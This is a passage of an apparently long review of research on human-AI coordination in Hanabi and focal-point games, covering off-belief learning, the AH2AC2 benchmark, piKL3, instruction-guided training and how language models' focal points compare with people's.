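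The researchers then divided the plays into narrower situations and blocked the eight that contributed most to the gap. Blocking the largest one lowered the score by 0.39 points, but blocking random plays equally often lowered it by 0.27, so most of the loss came from blocking plays at all rather than from which plays were blocked. Blocking the eight situations separately lowered the score by a total of 0.77 points. Blocking all eight at once lowered it by 1.84, because the agents had fewer other ways to act on the same information.

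We therefore can't tell how much players would lose without a convention from how often they use it or how large the gap is when they do. The agents also weren't retrained, and retraining might have reduced the losses. The method can't measure the value of hints that mainly people use, because the agents made too few of those plays to block.

### Strangers who learned the same rules

The gap was large even between people who had seldom played together. It was 22.1 points (95% interval 17.8 to 26.0) for pairs who met only once in the hanab.live games and whose players each appeared in no more than two games, compared with 26.6 for pairs with at least five games together. Some of the pairs who met only once may have played together outside the sample, but the result fits the idea that players arrive already knowing the same system. The players' gap was also larger than the agents' from the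 start, at 18.3 points over the first five turns compared with 6.8 for level 5.

The size of the gap alone can't show that players share a culture, because level-5 agents have no shared culture and reach about the same figure as the near-strangers. Players responding to a hint about one card by playing another is better evidence. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to produce such hints, because each level interprets a hint as if the level below had given it. If level-1 agents never hint one card to get another played, a level-2 agent has no reason to respond that way, so its partner gains nothing by giving such a hint. The same problem recurs at every higher level. People can avoid it by agreeing on the rule before the game.

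Playing unhinted cards is much riskier when the partners don't share a convention. In the 2017 games between people and hand-written agents, people played 778 unhinted cards. The failure rate predicted by a literal calculation was 72.2%, but 84.3% failed. The agents tended to hint playable cards, so the cards they left unhinted were less likely to be playable than the calculation suggests. These were not the same people as on hanab.live, so their skill may also have contributed.

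Experts' conventions thus respect colour symmetry in the standard game, but teaching determines which of the many symmetric conventions they use. Agents can reason their way to some of the same conventions, such as playing a card after a colour hint. But they can't be expected to work out a rule that a community happened to choose, such as one about the leftmost unhinted card.

The hanab.live players chose to join a community that publishes its conventions and expects newcomers to study them, so their games don't show how most people play Hanabi. An agent that learned their conventions could do badly with a casual partner. If that partner hinted one card only to describe it, and the agent responded by playing an unhinted card, the play would fail about 70% of the time, assuming it carried the average risk of the 193 plays.

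## How can one tell whether an agent has the conventions people expect?

The direct test is to have the agent play with many people, which is slow and expensive. Researchers more often measure how well separately trained agents play together, how well an agent plays with an imitation of a person, or how accurately it predicts recorded human moves. These measures can rank agents very differently. In a 2025 Hanabi benchmark, the entrant that best predicted people's moves was the worst partner for imitations of people.

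### Agreement between training runs

Cross-play measures whether agents coordinate with one another, so a high score doesn't show that they use the conventions people expect. If a laboratory ran the same program several times with the same random seed, every run would learn the same private code, and the cross-play score would equal the self-play score. Using different seeds prevents this, but every run may still learn a convention that the training method tends to produce and people don't use.

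In the 2020 Hanabi trial by Hu and colleagues, the self-play agent averaged 20.99 points with agents trained from other seeds but only 9.15 with people. Cui and colleagues found that other-play agents' scores dropped similarly when they played with Clone Bot, which imitates human players, instead of with each other.

A low cross-play score can also be misleading. Ma and colleagues' Hint-Guess agents split into two incompatible groups, which lowered their average score, but one group understood students' hints about as well as other students did.

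Cross-play also stops being informative once agents agree almost perfectly. The Hanabi agents that Forkel and colleagues trained with a large randomness bonus already score almost the same in cross-play as in self-play, so further gains could hardly show whether their conventions were becoming more human.

Agents from one laboratory might also agree only because they share code. Wolski and colleagues found little sign of this when they tested 22 versions of an other-play program for the card game Yokai. The versions differed in details such as the number of network layers, the initial weights and the learning-rate schedule. They trained eight agents with each version and kept the 11 versions that did well enough in self-play. The 95% interval for the average cross-play score was 4.61 to 5.17 for agents trained with the same version and 4.75 to 4.94 for agents trained with different versions.

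This result supports using cross-play to predict whether other-play agents from different laboratories will work together. It doesn't show how these agents would play with people, since no people took part.

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) describes a planned study of whether cross-play ranks agents in the same order as play with people does. One partner will control a spacecraft's main engine and the other its side thrusters. The two rankings differed in Siu and colleagues' 2025 Hanabi trial, where other-play beat off-belief learning with artificial partners but not with people.

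### The AH2AC2 benchmark

A human proxy is an agent trained on human games to stand in for people in tests. Dizdarević and colleagues built four for the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2), two for two-player Hanabi and two for three-player. They trained the proxies using 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, all played with H-Group conventions.

They began with behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the action a person took after each history. The resulting clones predicted people well but often lost when they played by themselves. The researchers then improved them through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the clone's behaviour:

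*L* = (1 − λ)*L*_play + λ*D*(π_clone ‖ π_proxy).

*L*_play is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, which pushes the agent towards higher scores. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the proxy's action probabilities are from the clone's:

*D*(π_clone ‖ π_proxy) = Σ_a π_clone(*a*) log[π_clone(*a*)/π_proxy(*a*)].

Suppose the clone plays a card 90% of the time and discards it 10% of the time. A proxy that plays it 80% of the time has a divergence of 0.04, but one that plays it 10% of the time has a divergence of 1.76. The proxy can therefore correct small mistakes with little penalty, but it is penalized heavily for replacing a firm human habit. The weight λ was 0.2 or 0.3 for the two-player proxies and 0.1 or 0.15 for the three-player ones.

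This second stage made the proxies much stronger. The two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 in self-play, 3 to 4 points more than their clones. They lost all their lives in at most 0.1% of games, compared with 11.4% and 17.7% for the clones. The three-player proxies averaged 20.88 and 21.21, about 14 to 16 points more than their clones, which had lost most of their games outright.

The researchers also checked that the proxies still played like people. On unseen two-player games, a proxy's top move matched the person's 63% of the time, compared with 67% for the clones. Proxies and clones worked well together. One three-player clone averaged 7.19 with copies of itself but 18.92 with two proxies. An agent refined from the same clone without the penalty averaged only 6.93 with two proxies.

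The researchers keep the proxies that serve as test partners on their own server so that entrants cannot train against them. Entrants can train on 3,079 released games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. They must register their experiment in advance, and they receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games. An optional second test measures how well the agent predicts moves in unseen human games.

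The table gives the initial leaderboard. Lower prediction losses are better.

| Agent | Two-player mean | Median | Prediction loss | Three-player mean | Median | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 | – | – | – |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 | 11.89 | 12 | 29.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 | 11.55 | 6 | 5.97 |
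| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 | 12.87 | 18 | 6.40 |
| Clone refined by self-play | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 | 14.03 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 | 6.34 | 0 | 8.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given H-Group conventions | 9.91 | 0 | – | 14.62 | 18 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | – | 14.38 | 18 | – |
| Plain clone | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 | 3.31 | 0 | 0.70 |
| *Trained on all the games:* human proxies | 22.76 | 23 | 0.54 | 20.86 | 21 | 0.62 |
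| *Trained on all the games:* best response to a clone | 22.59 | 23 | 5.00 | 18.80 | 19 | 7.53 |

A best response to a clone is an agent trained to score well with the clone as its partner. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with many self-play agents, including copies saved earlier in their training. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games in each condition. The AH2AC2 announcement lists the same results, but later entries on AH2AC2's public leaderboard may have scored higher.

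Other-play's two-player median of 19 is much higher than its mean of 13.91. At least half its games scored 19 or more, so the lower half averaged less than 9. Very low scores usually come from losing the third life, which gives a zero, so the agent probably coordinated well in most games and failed completely in many others. The mean alone would suggest a mediocre partner.

The ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the training method either. The other-play agent's network had no memory of earlier turns, whereas off-belief agents use a network with memory. Memory can't be essential, because the best response to a clone also lacked it and averaged 19.41. But other-play might have done better with the same network as off-belief learning.

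### Why a good predictor can be a bad partner

Among the seven two-player entrants measured on both prediction and play, the two rankings are only weakly related (rank correlation −0.21). The plain clone had the lowest prediction loss, 0.86, but the worst score, 2.12. Off-belief learning had the best score, 21.04, with a prediction loss of 1.33.

The benchmark measures prediction by showing the agent a human game up to some turn and recording the probability *p* it assigns to the person's next move. The loss is the average of −log *p*. A loss of 0.86 corresponds to a typical probability of about 42%, and 1.33 to about 26%. The best response to a clone, though a strong partner, had a loss of 10.82, or about 0.002%. This is worse than assigning equal probability to each of the game's 20 actions, which would give a loss of about 3.0.

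Predicting people's choices and matching them can require different behavior, even in Schelling's coin problem, where 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. The best predictor gives heads a probability of 6/7. If it also chooses heads with that probability, it matches a person about 76% of the time. An agent that always chooses heads matches 86% of the time, but its prediction loss is infinite because it gives tails zero probability. In Hanabi, a person may also have two equally good hints to choose from. An agent that always gives one of them plays just as well, but it predicts badly whenever the person gives the other.

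The mismatch remains even if we count only the agent's most likely move. On the two-player test games, the plain clone's most likely move matched the person's move 46% of the time, compared with 25% for the best response to a clone.

The prediction test also keeps an agent's mistakes from affecting the positions it sees later, because every position comes from a human game. An agent that would have lost a life three turns earlier is still tested on the position the humans reached. In a real game, a clone's mistake can lead to a position unlike any in its training data, where it is more likely to make another. Off-belief agents learn by playing, so they have dealt with many more of the positions their own choices produce.

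A few bad moves can also decide a game while hardly affecting the average loss. A two-player game on hanab.live lasts about 66 turns, or 33 for each player. Suppose an agent has an independent 3% chance of losing a life on each of its turns, and its partner never loses one. The team then loses all three lives in about 8% of games. If the agent's chance is 10%, the team loses all three in about 65% of games.

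Testing how well an agent predicts people's moves can still reveal that it has abandoned human conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues refined one two-player clone with eight values of the penalty weight λ. With no penalty, the agent's top-ranked move matched the person's only 33% of the time, compared with 67% for the clone, and the agent played badly with the clone despite doing well in self-play. With λ at 0.13, the agent matched the person's move 60.5% of the time and had the highest self-play score, 23.42. Raising λ to 0.70 brought the match rate back to 67%, but the agent then lost 113 of 5,000 self-play games outright, compared with none at 0.13.

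### What human proxies miss

An agent's score with a proxy depends on how well the proxy plays as well as on whose conventions it uses. Level-4 off-belief agents averaged 16.00 with Clone Bot, which imitates Board Game Arena players, and 21.04 with the AH2AC2 proxies, which imitate hanab.live players. But Clone Bot is an unrefined clone that makes more mistakes, so we can't conclude that off-belief learning suits hanab.live players better.

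Some proxies represent very few people. In the cooking game *Overcooked*, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trains each test proxy on three to five recorded human trials per kitchen. Keeping these trials out of the agent's training data makes the test fairer, but there are too few of them to show how much people vary.

The AH2AC2 proxies were trained on far more data, but it all comes from one community that teaches its conventions. The researchers also shuffled the colours during training, so the proxies couldn't learn a habit tied to a particular colour. This probably makes little difference in standard Hanabi, where H-Group's rules treat the colours alike, but it would make the proxies unsuitable for testing whether people use such habits.

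Dizdarević and colleagues did not have people play with the proxies, and leave that to future work. Their evidence that the proxies are humanlike comes from human game records and from clones of human players. The two-player proxies gave a hint on 45% and 48% of the turns when they could, for example, compared with 47% for people. But a proxy could match that average and still use different conventions, such as playing the rightmost unhinted card when people would play the leftmost. The researchers also examined one game move by move and found that the proxies followed H-Group conventions on 88% of moves. Among the exceptions, a proxy failed three times to play a blue 3 after receiving a hint to play it.

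Rare conventions are the hardest for a clone to learn. Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 of the released two-player games and measured its convention gap, which is how much less often its plays failed than one would expect from the hints' literal content. When a colour hint had just marked the newest card, the clone's gap was 59.9 percentage points, slightly above the 56.8 for level-5 off-belief agents. After a colour hint to a different card, its gap was −5.7 points, compared with 61.3 for people. When the clone played a new card that no hint had marked, the play failed 95.5% of the time.

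This suggests that the clone learned the common convention and lost the rarer ones. A second clone, trained on the same amount of level-5 play, kept most of its source's pattern, so cloning doesn't erase every convention. But the human clone lost every game with a copy of itself, so the researchers had to measure its conventions by pairing it with a level-5 agent. Since level-5 agents rarely hint one card to get another played, even a perfect imitation of a person would have misread many of their hints. The test therefore can't fully distinguish conventions the clone never learned from those its partner didn't share.

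Fukushima and Puphal did not test the official proxies, which might have kept more of these conventions. The official proxies learned from about 60 times as many games and then improved through self-play. In Fukushima and Puphal's experiments with clones of level-5 agents, clones trained on more data kept more of the original pattern.

### A test that combines the measures

A sound test would first compare how agents and human partners score in games with people. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) did this with Hanabi players of different skill levels. Two agents built from human data scored better with these strangers than human experts did, although each expert had played for more than 500 hours. Many of the experts usually played with people they knew, so skill among friends is a poor guide to what is possible with a stranger. A sound test would also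 use several agents from each training method and give different partners the same decks.

The second part would examine positions where plausible conventions recommend different moves. These can be too rare to affect overall agreement much. On hanab.live, for example, only about 3% of people's plays were of an unhinted card right after a hint to another card. An agent that got all of these wrong could still agree with people on nearly 97% of plays.

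Hayler and colleagues describe a small version of Hanabi with one life, in which the language model Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to GPT-5.2. The hint marked a playable red 1 and a useless yellow 1 that an earlier hint had already marked. Gemini expected its partner to play the newly marked card. GPT-5.2 assumed that both cards were useful, as H-Group's Good Touch Principle would imply, and played the older one. Examining this position reveals that the players didn't share that assumption, which can't be learned from the team's losing score alone.

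Researchers could show such positions to people and agents, ask each for a move, and calculate the chance that a person and an agent choose the same one. The coordination index measures this chance for two people. Researchers would need to test both giving and interpreting hints, because an agent may understand people's hints and still give hints that people misread.

People's reports would help identify problems that neither scores nor chosen positions reveal. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) recorded team scores together with ratings of workload, fluency, trust, coordination and satisfaction. In the Hanabi study in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), each of 94 participants played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a trained agent. Including a human partner can show whether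 people dislike the agent in particular or would be just as frustrated with any stranger.

If an agent scores well but often disagrees with people in the chosen positions, its partners may be adapting to it. Researchers should therefore report the first game separately, because by the fourth game a person may have learned to read hints that meant nothing to them at the start.

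## How can human data or language steer an agent toward human conventions?

An agent that treats equivalent options alike can't favour the one people prefer unless its designer supplies that preference. Researchers have drawn the preference from recorded human choices, a few observed moves and written instructions. One method based on human games, piKL3, averaged 17.2 points in Hanabi with strangers, while human experts averaged 14.5 with the same people. But the agent did much worse than the experts when the stranger was also an expert.

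### Measuring what stands out

Early focal-point agents did not learn from people. Kraus, Rosenschein and Fenster (2000), in *Exploiting focal points among alternative solutions*, gave simulated agents general criteria for finding prominent options. In one task, two robots had to choose the same object from a small set, and they nearly always did. But both robots ran the same algorithm, so their agreement doesn't show that a person would have chosen that object.

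In *Using focal point learning to improve human–machine tacit coordination*, Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein (2010) trained agents on people's choices. They scored every option on four features: centrality (being in the middle), extremeness (being the oldest candidate, for example), firstness (coming first in a list or being closest) and singularity (having a property that few other options share). A designer decides how to measure each feature in a particular game, and a learning algorithm estimates how much each one matters to people.

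For the largest dataset, more than 275 people played about 3,000 rounds online. Each round showed three identical piles of money on a board of coloured squares, and players tried to pick the pile that most others would pick. An agent trained on a plain description of the board did only slightly better than guessing, while one trained on the four features predicted roughly two-thirds of the choices. That figure slightly overstates how often the second agent would match a random person, because when several people saw the same board, the researchers counted the majority's choice as the right answer.

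The features also helped on a board with a new shape and textures instead of colours, where the feature-trained agent was still right about 62% of the time. The agent trained on plain descriptions fell to chance because what it had learned about particular squares and colours no longer applied. The task was much harder when players could choose any of eight squares, and even the feature-trained agent was right only 34% of the time.

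General features don't capture what people learn from their culture. Zuckerman and colleagues gave 81 students in Israel a version of Schelling's four-by-four grid problem. Forty chose the upper left corner, but 32 chose the upper right, which had not stood out in Schelling's sample. They probably did so because they write from right to left. An agent that always ticked the upper left would have matched 49% of these students, compared with 59% of Schelling's respondents. The wording of a question also affects what people choose. When asked "Heads or tails?", 23 of 30 people chose heads, but when asked "Tails or heads?", 16 of 29 chose tails.

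### Copying people and training with the copy

In a long game, a designer can't easily list the features that guide each move. Behavioural cloning avoids the need for such a list by learning from recorded moves, but the amount of data varies widely between studies. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) used about 30 games between people for each of four Overcooked kitchens, while the piKL3 researchers had roughly 240,000 two-player Hanabi games from Board Game Arena.

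The Hanabi clone, trained on human games, predicted 63.6% of people's moves. It averaged 19.72 points when playing with a copy of itself, while the games it learned from averaged 15.88. The clone always takes the move it considers most likely, which filters out many of the mistakes that individual players make. But it doesn't look ahead, so it has trouble imitating strong players who do.

A designer can also train a second agent as a best response to the clone, as Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) did in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. If the clone played exactly like people, the second agent would be the best possible partner for them.

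Real clones have gaps that the second agent can exploit. Suppose people almost never give a hint that repeats what their partner already knows. The clone must still respond to such a hint, but its training data contain few examples of how people do. If it happens to play its newest card, the second agent can learn to use redundant hints to mean "play your newest card". The team's score goes up, but a person wouldn't know what the hint meant. The second agent has learned a private code, much as agents do in self-play, except that only one side has adapted.

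The best response to the Hanabi clone averaged 23.19 points when paired with it, about 3.5 more than two clones scored together. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* suggests that this agent may have been exploiting the clone's flaws, though a partner that simply played better would also have raised the score.

### Choosing a convention from a few examples

Copying a whole strategy takes a lot of data, but choosing among a few good strategies may not. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained agents by self-play while rewarding them for agreeing with a few observed moves. In effect, each agent *i* maximises

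*J*(π) + λ Σ log πᵢ(*a* | *s*),

where *J* is the team's expected return and the sum covers the observed pairs of a situation *s* and an action *a*. The first term teaches the agent to play well, and the second favours the convention that its future partners use.

In one game, a speaker tells a listener which of three landmarks to go to, using any of 20 symbols. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark. If we know that the partners use one of these codes, seeing the symbol for one landmark leaves 342 possibilities, and seeing a second leaves 18. A listener trained only to copy observed moves failed badly because it had to learn both the code and how to move around from those examples. Self-play could teach movement, so a listener that also trained through self-play needed examples only to learn the code.

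In a traffic game with ten drivers, some training runs learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Twenty observed moves, two per driver, were enough for a new agent to learn the local rule, but far too few for it to learn to drive by copying.

Examples can even lead agents to a convention that self-play misses. In a hunting game, each player could collect plants worth 1 point or try to catch a stag, which gave both players 5 if they reached it together. A player who went for the stag early in training usually found no partner there, so ordinary self-play always settled on plants. With a moderate number of examples from agents that hunted together, new agents often learned to hunt too. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) explains that such examples enlarge the "basin of attraction", the set of starting points from which self-play reaches the convention.

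But no people took part in these experiments. The examples came from trained agents that all followed one convention and played it well. Examples from people could mix several conventions and include mistakes, and a handful of such examples might mislead the agent.

### Staying close to human play

piKL3 keeps an agent close to human habits throughout its training, unless leaving them is worth enough points. Its basic rule gives action *a* the probability

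*P*(*a*) ∝ π_human(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ).

Here π_human(*a*) is the clone's estimate of how often people take the action, and *Q*(*a*) is the final score the agent expects after taking it. These probabilities maximise the average *Q* minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from human play, so λ sets how large a gain in expected score justifies departing from human habits.

Suppose a player can give hint A or hint B, the partner would respond equally well to either, and people choose A 70% of the time. Because *Q* is the same for both hints, it cancels out, and an agent following the rule also chooses A 70% of the time, whatever λ is. Taking the most probable action every time usually works better in cooperative games, and here that means always giving hint A. Other-play gives no reason to choose A unless some symmetry-respecting feature of the game makes A better.

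Now suppose hint B is worth half a point more. The ratio of the two probabilities becomes

*P*(B)/*P*(A) = (0.3/0.7) · exp(0.5/λ).

| λ | Probability of B when it is worth 0.5 more | Advantage B needs to overtake A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 8.5 points |
| 2 | 35% | 1.7 points |
| 1 | 41% | 0.85 points |
| 0.5 | 54% | 0.42 points |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.08 points |

An agent that always takes the more probable hint switches from A to B when λ falls below about 0.59. A stronger habit is harder to override. If people chose A 99% of the time, B would need an advantage of about 4.6λ instead of 0.85λ. A large λ therefore preserves human mistakes along with human conventions. Lowering λ lets the agent correct those mistakes but also gives it more freedom to exploit errors in its model of people.

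The method applies this trade-off in three stages:

1. The researchers build a better model of people. For each move, a search program draws possible hidden hands, tries every legal action and plays the games out to estimate *Q*. It then applies the rule with λ drawn from around 1, 2, 5 or 10, to imitate players of different strengths. The researchers generated 250,000 games this way, which kept 500 graphics processors busy for 42 hours, and trained a network to imitate the results. Paired with itself, this network averaged from 21.81 points at λ = 10 to 22.66 at λ = 1, compared with 19.72 for the original clone.
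2. They train an agent to play well with this model. During training, the agent chooses the action with the highest *Q*(*a*) + λ log π_human(*a*), which is also the most probable action under the rule. They set λ to only 0.1, so human habits mostly settle near-ties.
3. They add search while the agent plays, because a person may lead it into positions it never met in training. The search uses the rule with λ = 2, but replaces π_human with the trained agent's own policy. It therefore overrides the agent mainly when its intended move looks like a serious mistake.

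### Experts, agents and strangers

The researchers tested piKL3 with 56 people recruited from Reddit, Board Game Arena, social media and Hanabi chat groups. Each person played one game with piKL3, one with the best response to the original clone and one with a human expert, in random order. Players couldn't chat, and random usernames hid their partners' identities. The agents paused before moving so that their speed wouldn't reveal that they were agents. A team that lost its third life scored zero.

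| Strangers' own skill rating | People | With a human expert | With best response to clone | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginner | 17 | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate | 23 | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Expert | 14 | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| All | 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |

The researchers conclude that both agents outperformed the experts. The overall averages are weak evidence for this, because the agents' leads of 2.2 and 2.6 points each have a standard error of about 1.9 if we treat the games as independent. The results by skill level are more informative. When paired with the 42 people who didn't call themselves experts, the human experts averaged 11.7 points, the best response 16.7 and piKL3 16.5. Pairs of experts averaged 23.1.

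Experts' conventions probably helped them play with people who knew those conventions and hurt them with people who didn't. The agents were trained on games from Board Game Arena, which has a broader mix of players, while experts tend to play on other sites. An agent trained on expert games might have shown the opposite pattern.

This trial found no clear difference between piKL3 and the simpler best response. The researchers thought piKL3's model of stronger players might help more with experts, so they asked experts to alternate between the two agents for up to 20 games. The experts knew which agent they were playing with and earned $0.60 per point. They averaged 22.23 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.21 over 111 games with the best response. They reached a perfect 25 in 31.9% of games with piKL3 and 22.5% with the best response.

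These differences favour piKL3 but could be due to chance (*p* = 0.097 for the score and 0.058 for perfect games). The researchers lacked the resources to test the stages separately, so we don't know whether any improvement came from the better human model, the pull toward human habits or the extra search. With either agent, experts scored higher in these repeated games than experts had in the single anonymous games. They may have learned how the agents played, but the pay and the people were also different.

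### Telling the agent what to do

A person who knows which convention they want can describe it. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) turns written instructions into a training signal with a method called instructRL. A language model scores how well each action fits the instruction, and the agent learns to prefer actions that fit well unless others earn sufficiently more reward.

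The first test was a small game with five balls, some worth +1 and the rest −1. Alice can see the values and Bob can't. On each turn Alice says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either takes a ball or ends the game. A ball that Bob takes goes back on the table, now worth −1. The natural plan is for Bob to take the ball Alice names and to stop when she repeats a number. Agents trained the ordinary way learned codes that scored just as well but followed no obvious pattern.

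Hu and Sadigh then gave Bob's language model the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner". In all ten training runs, the agents learned the natural plan. The instruction didn't cover when to stop, which the agents learned from the rewards. The language model only had to steer them toward one of many good codes.

For Hanabi, they wrote two opposite instructions. One told the agent to play cards that its partner marked with a colour hint, and the other told it to play cards marked with a rank hint. GPT-3.5 received the instruction and the partner's last move, and answered whether the agent should take each kind of action. A "yes" counted as 1 and a "no" as 0, which gave

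*p*_LLM(*a*) ∝ exp(β · answer).

The agent chose the action with the highest *Q*(*a*) + λ log *p*_LLM(*a*), which gave an approved action an advantage of λβ over a rejected one. This resembles piKL3's training rule, with the language model's judgement in place of human data. The researchers started from a level-1 off-belief agent and changed λ gradually during training. Using GPT-3.5 cost them about $200 in total.

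They ignored the model's confidence in its answers because that confidence could depend on irrelevant labels. For example, when a hint had marked cards A and C, the model gave a higher probability to playing card B than card E, though the hint had marked neither.

Both instructions produced strong agents that relied on the intended kind of hint, and separately trained agents averaged about 23.8 points when they played together. Ten people then each played three games: one with an agent trained without an instruction, one with an agent trained with an instruction they didn't see, and one with an agent trained with the other instruction, which they read first.

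| Agent | Average score | Games lost outright |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction in training | 9.80 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed, but the person didn't see the instruction | 7.80 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed, and the person read the instruction | 18.70 | 1 of 10 |

The instruction helped only when the person had read it too, even though the agent had been trained to follow a convention that experienced players use. In this trial, the instruction worked as an agreement made before the game, which is often practical but isn't coordination between strangers. The researchers didn't give anyone a description of the uninstructed agent's strategy, so some of the nine-point gain might have been possible without instructRL.

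### Getting by with less human data

piKL3 needed hundreds of thousands of games, and few activities have such records. On the AH2AC2 benchmark of 2025, training the best response to a clone on only the small released dataset cost about three points with two players and seven with three.

Written conventions are even easier to obtain. Giving H-Group's rules to DeepSeek-R1 improved its two-player scores on the same benchmark but hardly changed its three-player scores. Language models have improved greatly since then, so these scores are a poor guide to what written conventions could achieve now. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) also examines how language models coordinate as players. No trial described here has shown that an agent built from a small amount of human data can match piKL3's results with real people.

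### Breaking ties as people do

Hu and colleagues designed other-play to handle ties by ruling out any preference that a relabelling would reverse, whereas a prior drawn from human data keeps such a preference if people have it.

Human data helps an agent coordinate only while its partner resembles the people in the data. An agent trained on the choices of Schelling's respondents would have expected the upper left corner, but nearly as many of the Israeli students chose the upper right. Most of piKL3's lead over human experts came from games with partners who played more like the people on Board Game Arena.

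A designer can combine the two approaches. The piKL3 researchers, like the AH2AC2 researchers, shuffled the colours in the human games. Their clone could therefore learn habits about positions and types of hint, but not the colour-order rules that H-Group players use in some variants.

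## Do language models share people's focal points?

Language models share some of people's focal points, but they agree with one another far more than they agree with people. When asked to name the same flower as an unseen partner, both people and models usually say "rose". For a disease, about half of people say "cancer", while models most often say "influenza". An agent trained by other-play can't use such names, whereas a language model has learned from text what people associate with them. This helps the model coordinate only if its partner uses the names in the same way.

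### How often would a model match a person?

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) adapted Mehta and colleagues' comparison of picking and matching. They put twelve open questions, such as naming a city or a colour, to 301 people in the United States and 16 language models. Each person had one of three tasks: give any valid answer, try to match a partner's answer, or try to differ from it. People's partners were other people, and models' partners were other models. Each model answered every question 50 times per task, with no memory of its earlier answers. The table shows how often two answers agreed, averaged over the questions.

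| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Copies of a model agree 58% of the time even when they have no reason to, which accounts for much of their success at matching. But the models also adjust to the task. When they could name any positive number, they most often said 7 and said 1 only 6% of the time. The share saying 1 rose to 79% when they were trying to match.

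Language models' similarity to each other is a disadvantage when they need to give different answers. Models tend to reject the obvious answer and then settle on the same less obvious one. When asked for a letter, for example, they said Q a third of the time. One model, Gemma 3 27B, agreed with its copies about 92% of the time whichever task it had. Models did better when they listed up to 100 valid answers and then chose one at random, with copies agreeing only 12% of the time.

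Ballestero and colleagues did not pair people with models, but they list the most common answers from each group, which is enough to estimate how often a person and a model would match. If a share *pᵢ* of people and a share *mᵢ* of model responses give answer *i*, the probability of a match is Σ *pᵢmᵢ*. The table applies this formula to eight of the questions. The estimates in the last two columns are slightly low because they use only the five most common answers from each group.

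| Question | People's favourite | Models' favourite | Two people match | Person and model match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | Rose (84%) | Rose (94%) | 71% | 79% |
| Colour | Blue (60%) | Blue (82%) | 44% | 54% |
| Letter | A (73%) | E (50%) | 54% | 37% |
| City | New York (50%) | Paris (53%) | 30% | 26% |
| Car maker | Ford (47%) | Toyota (98%) | 29% | 23% |
| Number | 2 (33%) | 1 (79%) | 17% | 17% |
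| Month | November (36%) | January (51%) | 22% | 16% |
| Disease | Cancer (51%) | Influenza (33%) | 28% | 12% |

Over all twelve questions, a person and a model would match about 30% of the time, almost as often as two people do. Where the models' favourite answer differs from people's, it is often popular with people anyway, as Toyota and Paris are. An agent that always gave people's favourite answer would do much better, matching them 49% of the time. A model matches other models 53% of the time, but that is a poor guide to how well it would match people.

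Some of the differences come from time and place. The people answered on 24 November, which probably explains why November was their most common choice of month. Their most common number was 2, whereas the models favour 1, as did Schelling's respondents and Mehta and colleagues' matching group.

The prompts described the partner as another language model, so the task was not to match people. Changing the partner to "another person" hardly affected how often copies of the same model agreed. But the agreement rate doesn't show whether the models' answers moved closer to people's favourites, since copies could agree just as often on different answers.

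In November 2025, the researchers collected answers from models including GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3. Newer models have replaced most of them, and two were no longer available when the researchers ran some of their follow-up tests.

### Equal agreement on different answers

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* compared more than 20 models with people on the questions that Bardsley and colleagues used in Amsterdam and Nottingham, 14 from each city. Each question has a short list of options, and the researchers multiplied the coordination index by the number of options so that choosing at random scores 1 whatever the list's length. Their main results come from seven models in the Llama 3, Qwen 2 and GPT-oss families, and newer models have since overtaken all seven.

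People who were trying to coordinate scored 1.85 on the Amsterdam questions and 2.18 on the Nottingham ones. Three Llama models pooled together scored 2.24 and 2.50, and two Qwen models scored 1.92 and 2.14. All seven models pooled together scored about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

A high score shows only that the models agreed with one another. One Nottingham question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to match each other mostly chose Florida and scored 2.88. Models whose prompt recommended the option most unlike the others scored 2.86, but they mostly chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States, so a person and a model would seldom have matched.

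Other questions produced similar differences. People overwhelmingly chose "win money" from a list of prizes, while models most often chose "win chocolate". Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people guessing a partner's choice mostly said 2000. Models often chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

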